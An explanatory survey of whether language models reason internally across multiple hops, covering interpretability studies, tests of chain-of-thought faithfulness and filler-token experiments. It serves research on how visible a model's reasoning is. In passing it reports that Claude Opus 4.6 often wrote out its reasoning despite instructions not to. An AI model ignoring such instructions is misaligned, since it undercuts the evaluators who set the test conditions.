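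With tables, the task reduces to finding matching words, and the model needs no knowledge of its own. It still has to follow the links in order, and it can do so in the same number of layers, so Opus 4.5 must have enough depth for three dependent lookups. But it usually can't use the result of one lookup to find another fact in its weights, which matches the results of the training experiments on much smaller networks.

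The task is even harder when the facts are in ordinary prose. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gave models two documents, one identifying the bridge entity and one containing the answer. In the paper's example, the question is which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says she was chief of protocol. The paper excluded every question that the models could answer with a document missing, then varied the languages of the question and documents.

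Meng and colleagues also asked the two single questions separately. When everything was in Chinese, their main model, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, had answered both single questions correctly for 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. The figure was 14% in English and 3% in Russian. These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's compositionality gap of 40%, because they are shares of all wrong answers, including those where the model had failed to find one of the facts, which the compositionality gap leaves out.

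The model also often did the opposite, answering the two-hop question correctly but failing to name the bridge entity when asked. With Chinese questions and at least one document in another language, this happened for 33% of the correct two-hop answers. With English questions, the figure was 12%. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, given the filter. Removing words from the first document also made the right answer less probable, so the model was using that document even though it couldn't state the intermediate result. Some of these failures may be due more to language than to reasoning, since the model sometimes answered in the wrong language when languages were mixed. In either case, failing a single-fact question doesn't prove that the network lacked the information, and studies that exclude these cases may discard some successful combinations.

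For the questions where Gemma had both answers but failed to combine them, Meng and colleagues supplied the two single questions as steps. The average score for how closely an answer's words matched the right ones rose from about 7 to 40 out of 100. Just telling the model to think step by step helped less. Written steps therefore don't guarantee success, because the model also has to choose the right steps.

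### Models tested later in 2026

By the summer of 2026, large open models were also having moderate success. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task asks for a letter in a name that the model first has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 answered 61% of these questions directly and Kimi K2 69%. Both scores are higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 46% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, but the letter task is easier. Its second step is spelling, which requires no further fact about the world, and a guess among 26 letters is more likely to be right than a guess among award winners.

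The two models did much worse at adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 got 21% right and Kimi K2 got 27%. Unlike K2, the later Kimi K2.5 was trained in reasoning, and it got 39% right with its reasoning suppressed.

Brauer and colleagues don't report how often DeepSeek V3 could recall each number alone, but a related task gives a rough idea. It got 54% right when it had to recall one number and add another that the prompt supplied. Squaring that score gives 29%, which allows for two recalls and two additions, although a two-number question needs only one addition. The actual score of 21% was lower still. Combining two recalled numbers seems to have cost something beyond the separate chances of error, unless the facts in the two tests differed in difficulty. (Brauer and colleagues also ran the two-number test on a compressed copy of the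 model, though they found that compression made little difference to the benefit from filler.)

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on these results. In September 2026, Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He told both models to give the answer as their first token and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

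Four of the questions form a graded series. Each asks for the inventor a city's airport is named after, then the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. The city is always Belgrade, but the questions differ in how the model has to find it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
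|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

This design partly makes up for the lack of single-fact scores, because each question contains the one above it. Astra can surely state where Einstein was born, but adding that fact cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%, so its low accuracy on the longest question came from the number of steps rather than a missing fact. The drop from 70% to 62% is small enough to be chance, since each score comes from fifty attempts.

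Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. He made up the questions, so Astra is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. But he calls the test unsystematic and says Astra may have answered some questions without completing every step internally. Answering directly, both models also failed all twenty attempts at a short cipher puzzle.

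*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, reports similar results from a broader comparison of Astra and the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 tests. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 63% on a task that requires a series of lookups, while Astra scored 100%, even with ten lookups in a row. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%. The improvement was much smaller on some puzzles, such as sudoku, where GPT-5.5 solved 25% and Astra solved 31%.

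The same work tries to express direct answering as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The Astra estimate depends on a strong assumption, that it would score zero on ten imaginary tests with tasks of two to 96 hours. The calculation adds these tests because Astra had nearly perfect scores on so many of the real ones that they no longer showed where it would fail. Without the imaginary tests, the best single estimate is two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an earlier forecast had expected models to pass seven minutes only by 2028, and even the low end of Astra's plausible range, eight minutes, is beyond that.

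### Why the limit moved

GPT-4 could hardly answer Greenblatt's two-hop questions, while Astra often manages five steps. Extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since Astra is among the models whose depth OpenAI's chief scientist put within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra must also use its layers far more effectively.

Astra may be a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of 44 layers from the weights of 22. The news site The Information reported that Astra uses this technique, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra does, but credits most of its quality to better training methods and data.

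Subramani suspects that looping helps by letting a network retrieve facts from its early layers on a later pass. If the first pass identifies Lennon, the second can retrieve facts about him from layers that an ordinary network would already have passed. But small looped networks had mixed results in the training experiments, so looping alone would not be a sufficient explanation even if the report about Astra is right.

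Whether a question with a fixed number of hops requires written steps depends on the model and the facts it has learned, not on the question alone. Opus 4.5 needs written steps for most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, although it has learned nearly all the facts. A later model may answer the same questions in one pass. Anyone who credits an inference to a whole chain because no single pass could make it therefore has to specify which model wrote the chain, and the claim may be false for the next model. The claim is safer for lists of permutations because, if the standard conjecture is true, every model of fixed depth needs written steps once the list is long enough.

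## What happens inside the model during and between forward passes

Researchers can't tell from a model's score on two-hop questions where its failed attempts went wrong, or whether it used the bridge entity to reach its right answers. To find out, they read concepts from the vectors inside the network, and change those vectors to see whether the answer changes.

Reading a representation from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a pattern of activity that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language, or showed a picture of it. To rule out that the pattern stood for bridges or landmarks in general, the researchers checked that only this bridge produced it at full strength. They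 then amplified it. When asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, the altered model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself", so the pattern did influence what the model wrote.

### The *Imagine* question, layer by layer

Biran and colleagues used both methods on six open models from 2023 and 2024. They phrased the question as an unfinished sentence, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To read a vector, they gave the model a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and replaced the vector for the placeholder "x" at the end of the list with the one they wanted to read. If the model then wrote "John Lennon" and described him, they concluded that the vector had represented Lennon.

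They read vectors at two positions, "Imagine", where the network can first identify the performer, and "is", where it has to produce the answer. When the models answered correctly, the performer, such as Lennon, was readable at the first position in 46% to 75% of cases, almost always in the early layers. Attention then carried information to the last position, mainly in the middle layers, where the answer became readable. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each event first occurred at these layers on average.

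| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information reaches "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The wrong answers come from questions for which the model knew both single facts. In these cases the bridge entity appeared three layers later than in the successes, and the last position seems to have collected information from "Imagine" before Lennon was represented there. A late bridge leaves fewer layers for the second lookup, and those layers may not hold the fact. This is only a tendency, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

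A few months earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had measured the two hops separately in Meta's LLaMA 2 models. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they replaced another song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and checked whether the network's internal vector became more likely to produce Wonder's name. At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

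For the second hop, they nudged the vector further towards Wonder's name and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. So the largest model was better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it, which could explain why GPT-3's compositionality gap didn't shrink with size. The results varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain national anthem, the second hop worked more than 80% of the time in all three models.

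If the second lookup fails because it starts too late, it should help to give the network its own late result at an earlier layer. Biran and colleagues tried this, under the name back-patching. They recorded the vector at position $i$ in a later layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer $\ell_t$ at the same position:

$$h_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s.$$

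The layers in between then processed it a second time. Depending on the model and the position, between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers became correct for at least one choice of layers.

Some of these successes may be luck, because a 32-layer model offers 496 such choices and only one had to work. Biran and colleagues use back-patching to analyse failures, and they expect that writing out the steps would be a far better way to get right answers. Writing "John Lennon" has an effect similar to back-patching, but with words instead of a vector.

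Lateness can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues gained almost nothing by storing the second fact in later layers, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network's upper layers may never have learned to look up some facts. Also, in 33% to 65% of the failures that Biran and colleagues examined, the right answer was readable at the last position, although the model wrote something else. The reading method may have contributed to this, because it sends the copied vector through further layers in the second prompt, and these could finish a lookup that the original run had only begun.

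In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that networks resolve longer questions one hop after another. They applied the same reading method to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, they found nothing that contradicted the order Biran and colleagues described. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at its own position at layer 5.6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and that later layers select among them.

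If an answer appears before the facts it depends on, the model is very unlikely to have derived it from those facts in order. Early recall may come from associations between the question's words and the answer, in which case some of the four-hop successes are shortcuts. The disagreement matters less for two-hop questions, where both studies find that the bridge tends to appear before the answer.

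### A network small enough to take apart

The lookups are easier to follow when the prompt supplies the facts. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network with one attention head per layer. Each input contained five unconnected chains of the form A → B, B → C, interleaved in random order, followed by the starting point of one chain. The network had to name the end of that chain. The names changed with every input, so the network could not memorise any links.

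At first, it learned to pick one of the five ends at random. It told ends from bridges by a kind of cancellation. A bridge occurs twice, once as the target of a link and once as the start of another, and the network counted the first occurrence for it and the second against it, which left only the ends as candidates. After roughly 800 training steps, accuracy jumped to 100%. The network now worked through the chain as follows:

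1. In the first layer, the target of each link copies the name of the link's starting point, so B also carries "A".
2. In the second layer, the last position, which holds the queried name A, finds the item that carries "A" and copies B from it.
3. In the third layer, the last position uses B in the same way to find C.

Each hop takes one layer, so a question with $k$ hops needs $k+1$ layers. Merging the links in parallel would take only about $\log k$ layers, but this network didn't learn to do that. A trained network may therefore run out of layers at far fewer hops than the proofs about depth imply.

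Guo and colleagues found that three open models with seven or eight billion parameters also guessed at random when a prompt contained unrelated chains, and that a little fine-tuning fixed this. These models evidently had enough layers for two hops but had not learned to use them for that when the prompt contained unrelated chains.

### Steps that Claude takes without writing them

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a successful case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million features. A feature is a unit that often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then calculated which features had contributed to which others.

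The resulting diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step inference.

The diagram describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested its account on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. The study doesn't establish how common such inferences are, because the researchers chose cases that their method could explain, and the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

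A more systematic test came in 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a reading method called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an internal vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. In the notation used for cached state, they calculate for each layer

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right], \qquad j \ge i.$$

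The fraction measures how much a small change at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ alters the top-layer vector at the same or a later position $j$. The method averages this fraction over many positions in a thousand texts, multiplies an internal vector by the average, and converts the product into words in the usual way.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the spider component of the vectors for an ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

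They repeated the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, each time substituting a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new bridge entity in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge entity took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the network was using the bridge entity before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the ant component simply contains some "6".

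A model can complete more than one unwritten step in a single forward pass. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top rank in the lens about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 79% of the way through, and 49, the answer, only in the last layers. When the researchers intervened on these numbers, each one mattered at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

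Gurnee and colleagues call the concepts that the lens can read a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain shares a small part of its information among many specialised processes. Some tasks rely on the workspace and others don't. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens could read "Spanish" during all these tasks, but only some of them used it.

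When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest workspace concepts across a wide band of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-hop questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its performance on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, hardly changed. On mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This is the most direct evidence that written steps can substitute for internal ones, since the same model solved the same problems both ways.

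Anthropic invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In it, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that he replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He warns that the lens will miss concepts that no single token expresses and will sometimes list concepts that play no part in the model's computation. So failing to find a bridge entity with the lens is weak evidence that the model never identified one.

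### What later positions take from earlier ones

Even a direct answer to the *Imagine* question uses two token positions. The network identifies Lennon at "Imagine" and looks up his spouse at "is". These two hops occur in the same pass if a pass is defined as processing the whole prompt, and in different passes if it is defined as processing one position. Either way, attention carries the information about Lennon from the first position to the second without his name appearing in the text.

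Models often compute information at an earlier position before a later one needs it. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the network retrieves "basketball", but also "Chicago" and other facts about him, before it has processed the words that determine which fact is relevant. The last position then collects the relevant one. Likewise, while the model is writing, the vectors at a position may contain much more information than it needs to choose the next word.

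Gurnee and colleagues showed that such content can reach a later answer. They told a model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activity and asked what it detected. While the model processed this message, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its vectors. In most trials the model reported the planted word, but only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. The word had not appeared in the text, and the researchers did not change the vectors at the reply's positions, so it can only have arrived through cached state. In ordinary use the text fully determines what the cache holds, but here the cache also held information that the researchers had added.

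Poetry offers a more natural test, because rhyming a line requires preparing its ending. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, when the network only had to produce "His", so the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

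To test whether later text depended on the two features, the researchers suppressed both and activated one for "green", at one position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the last word of the line. The words in between were the same, so the plan must have reached the end of the line through vectors stored at the line break, not through the text.

The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which leads up to a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a further test on 25 poems, they activated a new final word at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The line ended on the new word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, activating "rabbit" produced "Filled with stories that make pages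 hop and bounce like a rabbit."

A year later, Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with their lens. A model followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and when they used the lens to swap "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". This confirms that the model writes towards a planned word. But because they made the swap at every position, it doesn't show that later passes read the plan from the line break.

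### How widespread such plans are

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their features didn't cover every word. Other models seem to plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as a plan only if it caused a particular later word and also shaped the words before it. When a sentence called for "accountant", the models that planned represented that word early enough to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability grew with model size, but even the larger models rarely planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

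Several groups have looked for the plan's location by changing the network's activity at one position and checking the rhyme many tokens later. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes constructing such a change by averaging the activity at a position over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracting the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and adding the difference to the activity for a new line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used changes of this kind on three large open models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, changing the activity at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme only in the lower layers. From around layer 30, changing it at the line break worked instead, and redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes. The network had evidently moved information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

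In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, changing the last word had an effect at every layer tested, but changing the line break had none. These models apparently attend back to the rhyme word when they produce the rhyme. They still use cached state, but that state belongs to a word in the text and need not contain a choice of ending.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that Anthropic's result also held in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July 2026 withdrew much of that claim. Changing these models' features affected the rhyme when done at the last position before it, in the same forward pass that writes the rhyme, but had no effect when done at the line break. So the evidence for a plan stored well before its use is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and fairly good for Gemma 3 27B, where the plan may concern only the sound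 of the ending, but it does not extend to language models in general.

A rhyme is also simpler to carry forward than an intermediate result in an argument. The closest evidence for carrying forward such a result comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". The model was thus doing arithmetic unrelated to the text it was writing. But it didn't have to use the seven afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a later pass would have reused the result or calculated it again.

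A written chain of thought can therefore play different roles in the inference it spells out. Sonnet 4.5 can get from webs to spiders to eight legs in a single forward pass over the prompt, so if it wrote "spider" first, the word might only repeat a step the model had already taken. When Llama 3 8B identifies a bridge entity too late for the second lookup, writing the name lets the model start that lookup from the bottom layer. In the rabbit couplet, the model prepared an ending at one token position and wrote towards it at later ones, and no word of the plan appeared until the end. The finished text looks much the same in all these cases, so researchers have to alter the written steps to learn whether the answer depended on them.

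## Experiments that cut, replace or blank out the written reasoning

When a model answers better after writing out its steps, the written tokens may hold results that later steps depend on. They may instead just give the network more positions to compute at, in which case a row of dots would help as much. Or they may only state an answer that the network reached before it wrote anything. Such a chain cannot have improved the answer, but a model's average score can still rise if chains improve its answers to a few questions, even when most chains only state an answer already reached.

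Researchers try to separate these roles by interfering with the chain. Each role predicts a different pattern of results.

| Role of the tokens | Cut the chain short | Alter a written result | Put dots in its place | Look inside the network beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold results | answer changes | answer changes to match | benefit disappears | no answer yet |
| Give room | answer gets worse | answer stays the same | benefit remains | no answer yet |
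| Report an answer | answer stays the same | answer usually stays the same | answer stays the same | answer already there |

Real chains can mix these roles, so the results are rarely as clean as the table.

### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. Its chains averaged about four sentences. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, asked the model to answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain.

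The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it got 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The middle columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

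| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model would mostly have given the same answers to the science questions without the chain, but its answers to the algebra problems depended heavily on it. Relying on the chain didn't always improve the answers. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the model's answers but made them hardly any more accurate, and on text completion it made them worse.

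If a mistake planted in the written reasoning changes the model's answer, this shows that later passes use the text, but not that they need it. The model might be able to work out the right answer in one pass and still follow a wrong sentence in its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains. This changed accuracy little, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the phrasing. Larger models depended less on their chains on most of the tasks, which fits the later finding that newer models can answer more multi-hop questions directly.

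### Sampling one sentence again

Forcing a model to answer early can give the wrong idea of which sentences in its chain matter. If the correct answer depends on a calculation that the model always performs near the end, every answer forced before that point will be wrong, and the sentences that led the model to the calculation will seem useless.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain for each. The chains were 144 sentences long on average. For a given sentence $S$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after $S$ and 100 times from just before it, where it could write a different sentence $T$. They then compared the final answers $A$, leaving out cases where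 $T$ meant much the same as $S$:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big].$$

The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if both sets of continuations lead to the same distribution of answers, and it grows as the distributions diverge.

By this measure, the most important sentences stated a plan or expressed doubt. Sentences containing recalled facts or calculations mattered less, although calculations had ranked highest when the researchers forced the model to answer early.

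One problem is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, for a total of 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which is between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so the number has 19 bits. The model then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic and settled on 19.

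Sentence 13 affected the final answer more than any other sentence in the chain, although it only chooses a method and contains no result. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives for the same place, and three of them led to wrong answers, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110. Whether the model solved the problem therefore depended partly on which sentence it happened to sample there.

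Calculations may score low because they are predictable. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will almost certainly write 419,430, so resampling that sentence changes little even if later steps need the figure. To test for such dependence, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Blocking the sentence with 419,430 had especially strong effects on the sentences where the model rechecked that figure. This method puts the network in a state that does not occur in training, but its results agreed modestly with those from resampling.

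The study was small and used problems whose outcome was uncertain, so decisive sentences may be rarer in ordinary use. Many sentences in a long chain seem to have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance.

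The same article reports a more radical result from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, where replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that the written tokens work like words people mumble to jog their memory, whose content hardly matters. That cannot be true of the algebra problems, where a planted mistake often changed the answer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that text works as an argument because it reads like one.

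### Dots in place of words

If intermediate tokens help only by giving the model room for more computation, meaningless tokens should help too. Lanham and colleagues replaced the model's chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for each question, and found no gain on any task.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can nevertheless learn to use dots. They trained small four-layer networks to say whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. With lists of twelve three-digit items, a network given dots before the answer was right 100% of the time, while one without dots was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, even though it had gone through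 its training data five times as often.

The task suits dots because its parts are independent. One dot's position can add the first and second items while another adds the first and third, and the next layer can check whether any remaining item completes one of these sums. To check that the network used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer using fewer dots. On slightly longer lists, 60% of the dots were enough for 98% accuracy, and accuracy fell with fewer.

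Networks trained only with dots did no better than networks given no dots. To learn to use dots, they also had to be trained on written chains of independent steps. When each written step depended on the one before, the networks learned to write such chains, but in eight of nine runs they could not use dots.

### Why dots add no serial depth

When a model writes an intermediate result such as "Lennon", that result enters the network again at the bottom layer, and the next step can start from there. A filler dot can't carry a result this way, because its input vector is the same whatever the network has computed. Later positions can use the work done at a dot only through attention at higher layers, so adding dots doesn't increase the serial depth beyond that of a single pass.

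Dots, like any other added text, make the corresponding circuit larger but no deeper. If the number of dots grows at most polynomially with input length, whatever a fixed-depth transformer computes with them stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Provided that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, the dots therefore can't let it compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations. They add places where the network can merge neighbouring permutations, but they don't add rounds of merging.

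Whether the prompt contains the dots or the model generates them makes no difference in principle. A token that is certain to come next carries no information, so generating it passes nothing on to later steps. If the model could choose between a dot and a comma, it could pass on one bit per token, and the text would no longer be filler.

Filler tokens help with some problems inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, let each filler token stand for one gate or wire of a circuit, so two transformer layers can carry out one layer of the circuit. Adding filler therefore allows more gates per layer. They prove that, with constant precision and a width proportional to $\log n$, transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, while transformers without filler cannot solve all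 of them. In their experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s only when they had filler.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ when given filler tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results hold for several kinds of attention and different widths.

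### Filler in released models

Newer models use filler without special training. In Greenblatt's tests, adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues found gains in two open models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models with the numbers 1 to 100 in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. The table gives the percentages of correct answers from the three studies.

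| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop questions | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop questions | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 72 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 46 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled numbers | 21 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 35 | 33 |

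The effect varies between models and tasks, and some reported gains are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but it often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so the remaining questions were probably easier.

Two or three successive lookups need only a few layers, so these models probably had enough depth already. Filler helps by giving the network more positions at which to find the bridge entity in an early enough layer to use it. Even with filler, no model that Greenblatt tested did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Either too little depth or too little practice would explain this.

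Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, one number was readable at the early filler dots and the other at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model was right, but was missing when it was wrong, even though both numbers were still there.

To test whether the answer depended on this content, they paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached state at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the cached state at the dots held information specific to the question, and the answer partly depended on it.

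The clearest comparison uses systems of equations in which each value depends on the previous one. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer's position. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to spread an ordinary single-pass computation over more positions, while written steps divide the work into separate computations.

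### Gains without reading the question

Filler can improve a model's accuracy even when the model cannot use it to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so nothing computed there could depend on the question. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 57.3% of the time with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with attention blocked. They suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the answer to a more favourable position.

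The kind of filler also affects accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the room it gives the model to compute. A list of animal names reduced the accuracy of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 91% to almost zero because the model wrote at great length instead of giving short answers.

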